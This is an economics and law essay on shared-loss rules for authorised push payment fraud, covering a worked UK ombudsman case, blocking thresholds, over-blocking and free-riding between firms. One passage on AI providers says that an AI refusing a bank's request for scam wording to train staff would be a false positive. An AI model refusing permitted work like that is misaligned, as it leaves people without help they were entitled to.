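# Joint liability among intermediaries: better fraud detection or defensive over-blocking?

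## The firms between a wrongdoer and a victim, and the ways to divide a loss

Joint liability among intermediaries makes two or more firms responsible for the same loss when a wrongdoer used all of their services to cause it. An intermediary here is a firm whose service the wrongdoer uses to reach a victim, such as a bank, a phone company or an AI provider. Rules that divide responsibility this way, called shared-loss rules here, compensate victims and may also push firms with money at stake to look harder for misuse. But those firms may find it cheaper to turn away anyone who looks slightly risky, even though most of those people would have done nothing wrong.

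Authorised push payment (APP) fraud shows the problem well. A criminal deceives the victim into sending the payment, so the bank receives a genuine instruction from its customer. British payment firms recorded £576.4 million of losses from APP fraud across 248,070 cases in 2025, according to *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which the banking trade body UK Finance compiles from its members' data. Based on victims' recollections, 17% of cases began with phone calls or texts, and these cases accounted for 28% of losses.

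### One fraud from start to finish

On the evening of 24 September 2024 a woman in Britain took a call from a man who claimed to work for her bank. He pointed to a pending payment that she did not recognise, appeared to reverse it, and sent her a text that arrived in the same thread as her bank's real messages. He told her that her accounts were at risk and that she had to move the money to a "safe account". She sent £20,000 at 7.29pm and £800 at 7.34pm from the account of a property rental company that her mother directed and for which she could make payments. At 7.43pm she sent £3,450 from her own company's account. She became suspicious only after the caller had taken out a £40,000 loan and wanted her to move that too.

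Three firms stood between the caller and the rental company's money: a phone company, ClearBank and HSBC. ClearBank held the victim's account, which made it the sending firm. HSBC was the receiving firm because it held the account the money went to. That account was a mule account, which criminals use to receive or pass on stolen money.

The phone company's chance to stop the fraud came when the text was sent. Criminals often get into business messaging services by posing as a legitimate business, and some can then choose the name that appears as the sender. Ofcom's *Combatting mobile messaging scams* (2026), a statement of new rules from the UK communications regulator, explains that a faked name can place a message in an existing thread. An operator can check whether a sender has the right to use a bank's name, and it can compare links and phone numbers in a text with lists of reported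 scams. Neither check helps against an "SMS blaster", a false base station whose messages can bypass the network's protections. The ombudsman's decisions on this case do not include the text's route.

Blocking a scam text can matter a good deal, because the text may arrive days before any payment. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5349159*, a case from October 2024, a woman gave her card details in response to a fake courier message. A few days later, a caller cited that message as proof that her account was in danger.

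ClearBank saw an authorised user send £20,000 from a property company's account. The account's largest recent transfer was £8,000, but the company had made one payment of about £149,000 in 2021 and two of about £166,000 and £99,000 in late summer 2022, and property businesses do make large payments from time to time. The Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between customers and financial firms. Its decision *DRN-6232226* recounts that an investigator first recommended that ClearBank refund half the loss, but the ombudsman who made the final decision disagreed. An on-screen warning would probably have failed, since the woman had clicked quickly through her own bank's warnings with the criminal guiding her. Only a block followed by a phone call might have exposed the scam, and the ombudsman did not think the payments were unusual enough to require one.

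The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6232235* covers HSBC's role as the receiving bank. HSBC had opened the account in August 2024 after checking a valid identity document, and the incoming sums matched the turnover it expected from the customer. Then £5,000 went out at 7.34pm, followed by card payments of £9,780 and £9,450, most likely the same evening. The ombudsman thought HSBC should have been concerned by the last payment, but it still had no good reason to refuse it. The merchants were plausible for that kind of business, and the victim had entered the account's real name because the caller had told her it was a temporary disguise for her funds. HSBC learned of the fraud shortly after midnight and blocked the account shortly after 9am. That was too slow, but the balance was already under £10, and only another £5 left the account because of the delay.

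Neither bank had to pay the rental company anything. But the bank of the daughter's own company had signed a voluntary reimbursement code and agreed to refund that company half of the £3,450, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6232247*.

Each firm held a piece that could pass for ordinary business. Put together, a text in a bank's name, a large transfer minutes later and a new account emptying within hours are hard to mistake for anything but fraud. No single firm saw all three. (Some pooling does now happen: UK Finance lists a scheme called Scams Signal, which gives banks real-time signals from mobile networks.)

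### Two kinds of mistake

When ClearBank let the fraudulent £20,000 payment through, it made a false negative. Stopping the legitimate £149,000 payment in 2021 would have been a false positive. The same terms apply to messages, accounts and requests. A firm's error profile is its mix of the two mistakes.

Holding every payment above £15,000 from that account would have caught the £20,000 payment and saved the rental company. It would also have held all three earlier large payments and missed the £800 one.

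Fraud systems usually estimate the probability that a payment is fraudulent, which is a finer test than a cash limit. The firm blocks the payment if the estimate is above a chosen level, called the blocking threshold. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is general.

| | Frauds stopped | Frauds missed | Legitimate payments stopped |
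|---|---|---|---|
| Original system, threshold at 50% | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Original system, threshold at 5% | 70 | 30 | 190 |
| Better system, threshold at 50% | 70 | 30 | 20 |

Either change halves successful fraud. With the lower threshold, though, the bank is readier to stop people but no better at telling a thief from a customer. A fall in fraud therefore cannot by itself show that detection improved.

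Over-blocking means blocking at a threshold so low that the harm to legitimate users exceeds the fraud prevented, so whether a low threshold is a mistake depends on how much each missed fraud and each wrongful stop costs. The 2025 losses UK Finance reported came from 519,433 payments and averaged about £1,110 each. At that average, the 30 extra frauds stopped at the 5% threshold are worth about £33,000. The lower threshold also produces 170 extra false positives, so the change becomes over-blocking if a wrongful stop costs the customer more than about £196. A birthday transfer that arrives a day late costs far less than that, but a missed deposit on a flat could cost far more.

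The fraud total can also mislead because sources date frauds differently. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, found a £73 million fall in APP fraud in the year after reimbursement became mandatory. UK Finance found a 19% rise in 2025. The regulator points out that Frontier counted a fraud on the date of the payment, while UK Finance counted it on the date the bank closed the claim.

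### Who bears the loss

The rental company lost £20,800. The law could place that sum in at least six ways.

- Under no liability, the victim bears the loss. The banks then have only their reputation and their customers' goodwill as reasons to prevent it.
- Strict liability on one firm makes that firm pay whatever care it took. If the law picks the sending firm, ClearBank owes £20,800 and HSBC owes nothing.
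- Liability for fault makes a firm pay only if it fell below a standard of care and the failure caused the loss. The ombudsman reasoned in much this way about HSBC, which was slow to block the account but paid nothing because its slowness made no difference.
- An equal split makes each of two firms pay half, whatever care it took. ClearBank and HSBC would owe £10,400 apiece. The UK has applied this rule to eligible APP fraud since 7 October 2024, thirteen days too late for this case.
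- Joint and several liability lets the victim recover the whole loss from any one liable firm, which may then claim a contribution from the others. If both banks were liable, the company could collect £20,800 from HSBC and leave HSBC to pursue ClearBank for its share.
- In a waterfall, the scheme takes the firms in a fixed order, and the first that has breached a listed duty pays the whole loss. If every firm has met its duties, the victim gets nothing.

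People use "joint liability" and its cousins loosely for several of these. Frontier Economics describes the UK's equal split as "shared liability". Singapore's waterfall has the title Shared Responsibility Framework, although IMDA's *Understanding the Proposed Shared Responsibility Framework (SRF)*, a guide from the country's telecoms regulator, shows a bank paying if it breached a duty, a phone company paying only if the bank did not, and nobody paying if both complied. When UK Finance calls for "shared responsibility", it means that technology and phone companies should contribute money as well. (Its members currently foot the bill, so it has an interest in the answer.)

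The loose vocabulary matters because the rules reward different behaviour. Where liability depends on fault, or on a list of duties, a bank can owe nothing if it meets the standard and keeps proof that it did. The standard may be broad. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5999962* quotes the voluntary code's requirement that receiving firms take reasonable steps to stop criminals from opening accounts, detect accounts that receive scam money, and respond when a scam is reported. The ombudsman concluded that NatWest had met this standard and so owed nothing. Under an equal split, a bank that complies still pays half the loss from any fraud that occurs, and it saves that half only if the fraud is prevented.

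Under joint and several liability, what one firm ends up paying depends on whether the other is solvent. If HSBC pays the victim in full and ClearBank is insolvent, HSBC's right to a contribution is worthless. In *Joint Tortfeasors*, Kornhauser and Revesz (2000) compared this rule with one under which each defendant pays only its own share. They found that neither rule deters wrongdoing better in every case, because the answer depends on how solvent the defendants are. In *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability*, Kornhauser (2013) explains that paying only one's own share works well when each defendant has caused a separate injury, since each then bears the cost of what it did. A fraud loss can't be divided that way, because the same £20,000 went through both banks and either could have stopped all of it.

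The term "joint liability", used loosely, doesn't specify when a firm owes anything or how the firms that owe divide the damages. Kornhauser and Revesz (1989), in *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors*, treat these as separate choices and analyse the division of damages under both negligence (liability for fault) and strict liability.

None of the six rules charges a firm for stopping a legitimate payment. Customers may complain or leave, and a regulator may object, but the rules themselves impose liability only for frauds that get through.

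### Three things to measure

Whether a shared-loss rule improves detection or merely encourages blocking comes down to three questions that somebody could, in principle, answer with data.

1. Does effort rise? Spending on fraud controls, checks on new accounts and monitoring of incoming money would all count as evidence.
2. Does accuracy rise? A firm has become more accurate if it catches more fraud without stopping more legitimate users, or catches the same fraud while stopping fewer.
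3. Do more legitimate users get stopped? This needs counts of delayed payments, frozen accounts and refused customers who turned out to be honest, and preferably some idea of what each stop cost them.

Fraud detection can improve while over-blocking increases. A bank might double its fraud team, become more accurate, and still stop more honest customers than before because it also lowered its threshold for blocking.

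Frontier Economics organised its evaluation similarly, with separate questions about what firms did, what happened to fraud, and whether payments became more cumbersome. But the second question is about the amount of fraud, and the table above shows why that is a poor proxy for accuracy. Frontier also had no control group, because the UK rules reached firms across the market at about the same time. The evaluators had to infer cause and effect from timing, interviews and firms' own records.

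Data on false positives are scarcer than data on fraud, partly because fraud victims have a reason to report, while blocked customers may not know they were blocked. Ofcom estimates that UK mobile operators block at least 600 million suspected scam messages a year. This shows that operators are making an effort, but without a count of mistakes it does not show how accurate the blocking is. If one blocked message in a hundred were legitimate, at least six million real messages a year would be lost. Ofcom's new rules, which take effect in stages during 2027, will require operators to identify and monitor false positives. Ofcom dropped a proposal to make operators tell senders about certain blocked messages.

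AI services form a similar chain. A model provider makes and serves an AI model, a deployer builds it into a product, and an agent platform runs AI agents and connects them to tools, accounts and payments. If a criminal used the chain to write and send "safe account" texts, the model provider might see the wording, the deployer might know the customer, and the agent platform might see thousands of messages going out. A bank could ask for the same wording to teach its staff to spot scams, and refusing that request would be a false positive.

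## How liability changes one firm's decision to block and its spending on detection

When a bank's system flags a payment, the bank must weigh a fraud loss it may have to repay against the trouble of stopping an honest customer. It has a financial reason to count only the part of each that it bears itself. A little algebra shows when this leads to over-blocking.

### The blocking rule

A payment is fraudulent with probability p, and a fraud that goes through causes a loss L. The firm must pay a share s of that loss, where s is 1 if it pays everything and ½ if two banks split the loss equally. Letting the payment through costs the firm psL on average.

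Stopping the payment costs the firm something only if the payment was legitimate, which has probability 1 − p. Call this cost m. It covers staff time, complaints, lost fees and any business the customer takes elsewhere. The firm saves money by blocking when

psL > (1 − p)m, which rearranges to p > m / (m + sL).

The right-hand side is the firm's blocking threshold. Greater liability lowers it, and costlier wrong blocks raise it.

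Society's threshold depends on the entire loss L, whoever pays it, and on the full cost of a wrong block, V, which includes m and everything the customer and the intended payee lose. The threshold is therefore V / (V + L). V is small for the short payment delays that UK law allows and much larger for account freezes like those in Thailand.

The two thresholds are equal when s = m/V, where s is the firm's share of fraud losses and m/V is its share of the cost of a wrong block. A firm therefore picks the right threshold if it bears the same share of both costs. It over-blocks if its share of fraud losses is larger, and lets through payments it should stop if that share is smaller.

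A firm that bears a tenth of the cost of fraud and a tenth of the cost of blocking legitimate transactions chooses the same threshold for blocking as a firm that bears all of both costs, but it has much less reason to spend money on detection.

The rule assumes that the firm estimates p correctly and cares only about money, and that a block ends the fraud. It also describes one firm acting alone, and firms can behave differently when several act at once. The rule treats s as fixed no matter how much care the firm takes, which does not hold under liability for fault. There, the firm's blocking decisions depend mostly on what the standard requires.

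### An example with three bands of risk

Suppose a fraud costs £1,000 and a wrong block costs £20, of which the firm bears £4. The firm handles 100,000 payments, which its system sorts into three bands. These figures are invented.

| Band | Payments | Frauds | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Middle | 2,800 | 40 | 1.43% |
| Low | 97,000 | 20 | 0.02% |

Society's threshold is 20/1,020, or 1.96%, so the firm should block only the high band. The firm's own threshold is 0.40% if it pays all of each fraud loss and 0.79% if it pays half. It matches society's 1.96% if the firm pays a fifth, because the firm's £4 loss from blocking a legitimate payment is a fifth of society's £20 loss.

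At all three levels of liability, the firm blocks the high band and leaves the low band alone. It blocks the middle band with half or full liability, but not when its liability is a fifth.

Blocking the middle band prevents 40 frauds worth £40,000 in total, but it also stops 2,760 legitimate payments, or 69 for every fraud. Stopping those payments costs £55,200, so society is £15,200 worse off. The firm bears only £11,040 of that cost, and customers and payees bear the other £44,160. At half liability, blocking saves the firm £20,000 in fraud losses and leaves it £8,960 better off, rising to £28,960 at full liability.

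None of this is an argument for zero liability. A firm that pays nothing towards fraud has no financial reason to block even the high band, where blocking would prevent £40,000 of fraud at a cost of £3,200 in wrong blocks.

### What a better detector is worth

Suppose a supplier offers a tool that splits the middle band in two. One part contains 300 payments, of which 36 (12%) are frauds, and the other contains 2,500 payments, of which 4 (0.16%) are frauds. A firm that bears a fifth or more of the losses would block the 300 and let the 2,500 through.

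Without the tool, the firm with half liability blocks the whole band and pays £11,040 for its wrong blocks. With the tool, it blocks 264 legitimate payments at a cost of £1,056 and pays £2,000 towards the four frauds it misses. Its costs fall to £3,056, so the tool is worth £7,984 to it. At full liability, the missed frauds cost the firm £4,000, and the tool is worth £5,984.

The tool is worth far more to a fully liable firm if the firm also bears the whole £20 for each wrong block. Without the tool, such a firm would not block the middle band and would lose £40,000 to fraud there. The tool cuts its costs to £9,280, of which £5,280 is for wrong blocks and £4,000 is for missed frauds.

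| Firm's share of fraud losses | Firm's cost per wrong block | Blocks the middle band without the tool | Value of the tool to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £4 | No | £0 |
| A fifth | £4 | No | £6,144 |
| Half | £4 | Yes | £7,984 |
| All | £4 | Yes | £5,984 |
| All | £20 | No | £30,720 |

Heavy liability reduces the tool's value because the firm can already avoid fraud losses in the middle band cheaply by turning away everyone in it. The tool saves the firm £4 for each honest customer it lets back in, but it also lets in four frauds that blocking everyone would have stopped. More liability raises the cost of those four frauds without increasing the saving.

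Up to a point, though, liability increases a firm's demand for accuracy. The tool is worth nothing to a firm with no liability. Its value peaks at £8,880 when the firm bears 27.6% of fraud losses, the share at which blocking the whole band starts to save the firm money.

In the row for a fifth, the firm sets its threshold exactly where society would, but it values the tool at only a fifth of the £30,720 the tool would save society. A firm has to bear the full cost of both mistakes to get both its blocking and its spending on detection right.

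The effect of liability also depends on what the tool does. A different tool might search the low band and pick out 500 payments, 10 of them fraudulent. Blocking those payments would prevent £10,000 of fraud and cost £9,800 in wrong blocks, so the tool is worth £200 to society. A firm with half liability would pay up to £3,040 for it, and a firm with full liability up to £8,040. Heavy liability can therefore increase a firm's total spending on detection while shifting that spending towards catching more fraud and away from sparing honest customers.

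### Reports of suspected money laundering

If the theory is right, firms should flag too much where missed wrongdoing costs them a lot and false alarms cost them little. Anti-money-laundering law comes close to this arrangement. Almost every country requires banks to report suspicious transactions to the authorities, and a bank that fails to report one may have to pay a fine. A needless report costs the bank some paperwork. It also wastes investigators' time and may put an innocent person under suspicion, as a false report did to the former US presidential candidate Bob Dole, but the bank does not pay for that. (A report need not stop the payment, so this is a test of how readily banks flag customers, not of how often they block them.)

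Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, models a bank that monitors a transfer and receives an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering. The bank can report the transfer or stay silent, but it cannot tell the government how suspicious the transfer is. The government then decides how hard to investigate, and it fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank did not report.

To illustrate the formula, suppose one transfer in 100 is laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. A transfer with a reassuring signal still has about a 0.11% chance of being laundering. If filing a report costs $50 and the government would uncover one in ten unreported cases, a fine above roughly $446,000 makes it cheaper for the bank to report even transfers that look innocent. The bank then reports every transfer, and the government learns no more about where to look than if it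 had received no reports.

As fines rise in the model, prosecutions first increase and then fall back to where they started. Society is then worse off than with no fines, because banks have spent money on monitoring and paperwork that bring no benefit. Takáts recommends lower fines or a fee for each report. The fee has the same effect as a higher m, and the government could return the money to banks so that as a group they lose nothing.

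US figures from the period fit this account. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects the reports, imposed $0.1 million in fines in 2002 and $35 million in 2004. The annual number of reports from banks and other deposit-takers rose by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But these are national trends with no comparison group. Prosecutors may have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001, for example, which would have reduced prosecutions whatever the banks did.

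Reports have kept rising. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, and more than $1.3 billion in penalties. It also suggests that a pile of weak reports may do less harm than Takáts feared, because investigators now search the reports as a database. They ran more than 63.9 million searches in the year, across these reports and others such as those on large cash transactions. Only 11.7% of the investigations opened by the US tax authority's criminal division started from a filing, but in 88.6% of them the main subject already appeared in at least one. A report that nobody would have acted on when it arrived can still be useful two years later. (FinCEN runs the system, so it has an interest in showing that it works.)

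European data give little sign that more reports lead to more convictions. Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025), in *Are Higher Suspicious Transaction Report Volumes Associated with More Future Money-Laundering Convictions?*, used reports from 28 EU countries between 2006 and 2014 and convictions up to 2016. Before they adjusted for changes common to all the countries, 10% more reports went with up to about 5% more convictions in later years, and reports and convictions were also linked within individual countries over time. After the adjustment, the link was much smaller and statistically insignificant. The extra reports may still have helped investigations into other crimes or deterred launderers, which the study did not measure.

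The best evidence on the quality of extra reports comes from Italy, and it suggests that pressure does not produce only junk. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) followed 736 banks in 2012 and 2013, of which supervisors inspected 325. The researchers compared the change in reporting after an inspection with the change at similar uninspected banks, and found that inspections raised the number of reports by about 18%. The effect came mainly from inspections that led to formal action, ranging from a letter of reprimand to a sanction.

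Italy's financial intelligence unit rates the risk of each report. High-risk and low-risk reports rose to a broadly similar extent, and the high-risk share did not change significantly. A lower threshold alone is hard to reconcile with this result, because it would add cases that look weaker than the ones a bank already reported, and average quality should fall. These banks had either become better at spotting laundering or started reporting cases that they already had good reason to report. The published version of the study, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks' reporting of suspicious transactions* (2024), found that the increase included reports that mattered to investigators. It also found suggestive evidence that both effort and screening skill had improved.

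Supervisors did not choose banks at random, so a hidden difference between the two groups could still explain part of the result. The pressure was also modest compared with a billion-dollar penalty. Takáts expects moderate fines to improve reporting and only excessive ones to ruin it, so both accounts could be right if the pressure on the Italian banks was still low enough for more of it to help.

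Italy had a less encouraging experience after it moved in 2009 from fixed reporting criteria to a system that relied on banks' own assessment of risk. In *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) found that the ratio of dismissed to analysed reports rose from 7.5% in 2008 to 20.7% in 2009, then fell to 5.4% by 2012. They interpreted the rise as crying wolf and credited the later fall to a new computer system at the intelligence unit. They also concluded that banks began reporting on weaker evidence, but they measured the strength of evidence by the number of reports relative to recorded crime, so this finding is partly a restatement of the rise in reports. They inferred from their model that missed laundering fell, but had no data on it.

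### Copyright takedowns and defensive medicine

Web hosts face a similar choice over copyright. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a host can avoid damages for a user's infringement by promptly removing the material after a valid complaint. The law also largely protects the host from the user's claims if it removes material by mistake but in good faith. European law can also hold a host liable if it knows about illegal material and leaves it up.

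In *The Multatuli Project* (2004), the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom placed a nineteenth-century text, long out of copyright, with ten Dutch providers and then sent each a bogus complaint. Seven removed the text. The sample is tiny, but the right answer was known, so the removals can be counted as errors. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample drawn from more than 108 million removal requests, nearly all sent to Google's search engine. In about 4% of the sampled requests, the material plainly did not match the work the complainant claimed to own, and another 28% raised questions about their validity. These are error rates for complainants, and they do not show how many of the bad requests Google accepted.

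US law instead gives platforms immunity for most other user content. Dickinson (2021) argues in *Rebooting Internet Immunity* that without this immunity, platforms might censor users or stop them from posting altogether. This is a legal argument without supporting data, but it follows the same logic as the blocking rule.

The data on medicine are better, but there is less agreement about what they show. Doctors may order unnecessary tests or hospital stays, which are a kind of false positive, to guard against lawsuits. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) studied elderly Americans with serious heart disease. In states that directly limited malpractice liability, hospital spending fell by 5% to 9% with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. *Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) used the fact that active-duty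 US soldiers cannot sue over care in military hospitals, while their families can. It found suggestive evidence that immunity cuts inpatient spending by about 5% without measurable harm to patients.

Paik, Black and Hyman (2017), in *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine, Revisited*, found no such saving in nine states that capped damages between 2002 and 2005. Hospital spending under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, did not change significantly, and Medicare spending on doctors' services rose by about 4%. The findings may differ partly because doctors carry malpractice insurance, so a change in the law affects their own share of the loss less than it appears to. Many also earn a fee for extra tests, which gives them a reason to order them regardless of the law.

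A needless operation is different, because the patient can sue over that too. Currie and MacLeod (2008), in *First Do No Harm?*, examined US birth records from 1989 to 2001 and found that caps on damages for pain and suffering led to more caesarean sections. If doctors had been operating mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits, the caps should have led to fewer. Greater liability need not lead to more intervention when the decision-maker can also be liable for intervening wrongly.

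### When wrong blocks drive customers away

Banks could object that £4 is too low for m, because a customer whose transfer fails at a bad moment may move to a competitor, and the bank then loses years of profit. In the example, a firm with half liability has the right threshold if a wrong block costs it £10, so lost business would need to add £6. If each departing customer costs the bank £200 in future profit, 3 in every 100 wrongly stopped customers would have to leave. At full liability, lost business would need to add £16, so 8 in every 100 would have to leave.

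Some firms do lose a good deal by blocking. *Disinformation, Stochastic Harm, and Costly Effort* (Khan and Wright, 2022) models a social media platform that loses users' attention and advertising revenue when it removes viral falsehoods. Without liability, it removes too few. The platform makes money from the harmful material itself, so it has a stronger reason to leave it up than a bank has to let a stolen payment through. Khan and Wright also find that no fine based on a fixed rule, however large, leads the platform to make the right effort. People who spread disinformation learn to get around the rule, so the platform can comply while doing less and less. Banks could face the same problem under a fixed list of anti-fraud duties.

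Competition can also make firms too lenient. Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026), in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, model banks that compete for customers while pooling their estimates of laundering risk. Stronger competition increases what a bank loses by flagging a risky customer, which gives it more reason to understate the risk. They propose rewarding each bank according to how closely its stated probabilities match what investigators later confirm, which penalizes both false alarms and misses. In their simulations, this achieved 87% of the best possible welfare, compared with 54% when each bank worked alone. They illustrated the theory with synthetic transactions and did not test it on real banks.

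In payment fraud, competition alone may not raise m enough. Customers can't easily choose a bank for its low rate of wrong blocks if banks don't publish that rate. A wrong block also hurts the person waiting for the money, who may not be the bank's customer. If every bank has the same liability, a customer who switches may find that the new bank blocks the same payment. The people most likely to look risky, such as recent immigrants with a short account history or traders with irregular income, may bring in far less than £200 in future profit, so the bank loses little if they leave.

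## What changes when two or more firms share the loss

ClearBank and HSBC each had a chance to stop the rental company's £20,000 payment. If the banks had been required to split the loss equally, staff at each could have assumed that the other was checking too. Making a second firm liable adds a second set of checks, but it also gives the first firm a reason to check less.

### Two firms and one fraud

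Suppose a fraud has to get past two firms. They catch it with probabilities q₁ and q₂, independently of each other, and if both miss it there is a loss of L. Catching a share q of frauds costs a firm cq²/2 per attempted fraud, where c sets how expensive detection is. The easy cases come first, so each further improvement costs more than the last. The total cost of an attempted fraud, counting the expected loss and both firms' effort, is

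(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)L + cq₁²/2 + cq₂²/2.

When L is smaller than c, this total is lowest if each firm catches L/(L + c) of frauds. If the firms split the loss equally, each counts only its own half and catches L/(L + 2c). If one firm bears the whole loss, it catches L/c, and the other catches none because it has nothing to lose.

The table sets c at £1,000, so a loss of £800 is 0.8c and a total cost of £490 is 0.490c. All money figures are averages per attempted fraud.

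| Loss | Rule | Each firm catches | Fraud that passes | Fraud losses | Cost of effort | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £800 | Best outcome | 44% and 44% | 31% | £247 | £198 | £444 |
| £800 | Equal split | 29% and 29% | 51% | £408 | £82 | £490 |
| £800 | One firm pays all | 80% and 0% | 20% | £160 | £320 | £480 |
| £400 | Best outcome | 29% and 29% | 51% | £204 | £82 | £286 |
| £400 | Equal split | 17% and 17% | 69% | £278 | £28 | £306 |
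| £400 | One firm pays all | 40% and 0% | 60% | £240 | £80 | £320 |

Under the equal split, each firm puts less effort into catching fraud because it pays only half of any loss and because the other firm will catch some of what it misses. Economists call this free-riding, which means doing less because someone else's effort also protects you.

Making one firm pay the whole loss lets less fraud through than splitting it equally, but it wastes money on detection. The first percentage point of detection costs a firm 5p per attempted fraud, and the eightieth costs £7.95. The fully liable firm pays for all eighty points, while the other firm doesn't pay for even the first. At a loss of £800, this waste costs slightly less than free-riding does under the equal split.

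At a loss of £400, the order reverses and the equal split costs less. The fully liable firm prevents £38 more fraud than the equal split but spends £52 more on effort. Free-riding is also milder when losses are small, because neither firm catches enough for the other to rely on. Doubling the loss from £400 to £800 doubles what a fully liable firm catches but raises what each firm catches under the equal split by only 71%. The two rules cost the same at a loss of about £732.

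These results assume that both firms are equally good at detection, which is often false, and they leave out innocent customers. They also assume that effort varies smoothly. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (Xiao, 2026) models doctors who can either approve an AI's diagnosis quickly or work out their own. With the model's chosen figures, doctors switch to the slower method only if they bear more than 60% of the loss from a mistake, so an equal split would not make them switch. The platform does best by putting 40% on them, so they keep approving the AI's answer and make errors 10% of the time instead of 5%.

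### Shares that add up to one

Holmstrom (1982) showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that this kind of free-riding is hard to remove by adjusting the shares. As Rasmusen (1987) explains, a member who shirks keeps the whole benefit of the saved effort but bears only part of the lost output.

Border's *Moral hazard in teams* shows that the best outcome requires each member to gain the full value of whatever its own extra effort adds. But if the members divide everything among themselves, their shares of each extra pound add up to one pound, so two members can't both receive all of it. This argument covers only smooth sharing rules, but Border also proves the result for other rules. In the fraud model, each firm would have to bear 100% of the loss to make the right effort, but an equal split gives each firm 50%.

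Holmstrom's answer is to have an outsider run a scheme in which the firms' payments do not add up to the loss. A regulator could charge each firm the full £800 for an £800 fraud, and each would then catch 44%. Justia's *Injury and Accident Law* makes the same point about accidents that two parties could have prevented. The surplus should probably not go to the victim, because, as Varian warns in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, people may seek out an injury if the payment for it is too large.

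Rasmusen also shows that the result can fail when the members dislike risk. This matters more for a small payment firm, which one bad month could ruin, than for a large bank, whose many fraud claims average out over a year.

Charging both firms the full loss to prevent free-riding would also encourage more over-blocking, unless they had to pay for blocking honest customers too. In the earlier single-firm example, a bank that paid half of each fraud loss already blocked too much.

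### Making the careless firm pay

A fault rule avoids the problem by sharply increasing what a firm owes when its care falls below a standard. Landes and Posner (1980), in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, showed that negligence rules can lead every party to take proper care if courts know everything relevant. This holds whether or not a party that pays the victim can recover a contribution from the others.

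Suppose the law requires each firm in the £800 example to catch 44% of frauds, and one firm already does. If the other also meets the standard, it spends £99 on effort per attempted fraud and has no liability. If it falls short, it owes the whole loss from every fraud that gets through, and its expected cost, including effort, is at least about £346 per attempted fraud. Complying is cheaper, so both firms comply.

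The victims then bear the remaining losses, which average £247 per attempted fraud. A small change to the rule would spare them this loss by having the firms split it equally if both met the standard, and having one firm pay everything if only that firm fell short. Complying would then cost each firm £222, still well below £346. In this model at least, the law can compensate victims in full and still get the right effort from both firms.

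Kornhauser and Revesz analyze a similar problem in which two firms dump waste at the same landfill, and each extra load does more damage than the last. Suppose one firm stays within the legal limit and the other exceeds it. Under joint and several liability, the careless firm pays for all the extra damage. If each firm is liable only for its own share, part of the extra damage is attributed to the careful firm, and nobody pays for that part. Strict liability does worse than a fault rule with joint and several liability, because a firm that dumps more also increases what the other firm owes.

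All this depends on someone knowing what proper care looks like. A regulator can count staff and read procedures, but it can't easily tell whether a bank catches 44% of frauds or 34%, because nobody has a full list of the frauds the bank missed. If the standard covers only missed fraud, a bank can meet it by turning away more honest people.

Fault rules also do little to limit how much risky business a firm takes on. Steven Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2024) treats the level of care and the level of activity separately. Guerra's *Sharing Residual Liability* illustrates the difference with driving, where someone who drives 10,000 miles is about ten times as likely to have an accident as someone who drives 1,000. A bank that checks every new account properly but opens ten times as many will probably end up with more mule accounts. Under a fault rule, it owes nothing for the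 frauds those accounts receive, but under an equal split it pays a share of each loss. The equal split therefore gives the bank a reason to open fewer accounts, including fewer for honest people.

### Whether one good check is enough

How much free-riding matters depends on how the firms' efforts combine. Varian illustrates three cases with city walls. In the total-effort case, there is one wall, and its strength depends on the sum of the builders' work. In the weakest-link case, the wall's strength depends on its lowest point. In the best-shot case, there are several walls, and only the highest matters.

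When protection depends on the sum of the parties' efforts (the "total effort" case), the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the rest free-ride. That may be the wrong party, since the best outcome is for the party with the lowest costs to do all the work. Putting the whole loss on the lowest-cost party achieves this. Lawyers call that party the "least-cost avoider", though Varian cites Shavell's warning that the idea is right only in rather special circumstances. The same analysis applies when protection depends only on the largest single effort (the "best shot" case).

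Sharing does much better when the defence is only as strong as its weakest link. For example, when a check compares the name the payer typed with the name on the receiving account, the sending firm has to ask and the receiving firm has to answer accurately, so neither can make up for the other's neglect. If the two firms have the same costs, an equal split can support exactly the right level of effort. Each firm bears half the loss and half the cost of a better check, so it faces the same trade-off as society. Holmstrom's problem disappears because a firm that cuts its effort can't rely on the other to fill the gap.

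However, low effort can also sustain itself, because neither firm gains by doing more if it expects the other to do little. If one firm has higher costs, that firm sets the level of effort for both, and under an equal split that level will be too low. Varian concludes that weakest-link cases generally need a fault standard, which also gives both firms a level to aim for.

Stopping a scam payment is usually more like a total-effort problem, since either bank could stop it alone. Account opening is closer to a weakest-link problem, because criminals can look for the bank with the poorest checks when they open a mule account. Splitting losses equally could therefore work well for account opening and badly for payment monitoring, even though the same two banks handle both.

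Timing can make free-riding worse. Varian finds that if one party commits to its effort first and the other sees it, total effort may be lower, and is never higher, than when they choose at the same time. The first party can do nothing and leave the work to the other.

### When one firm cannot pay

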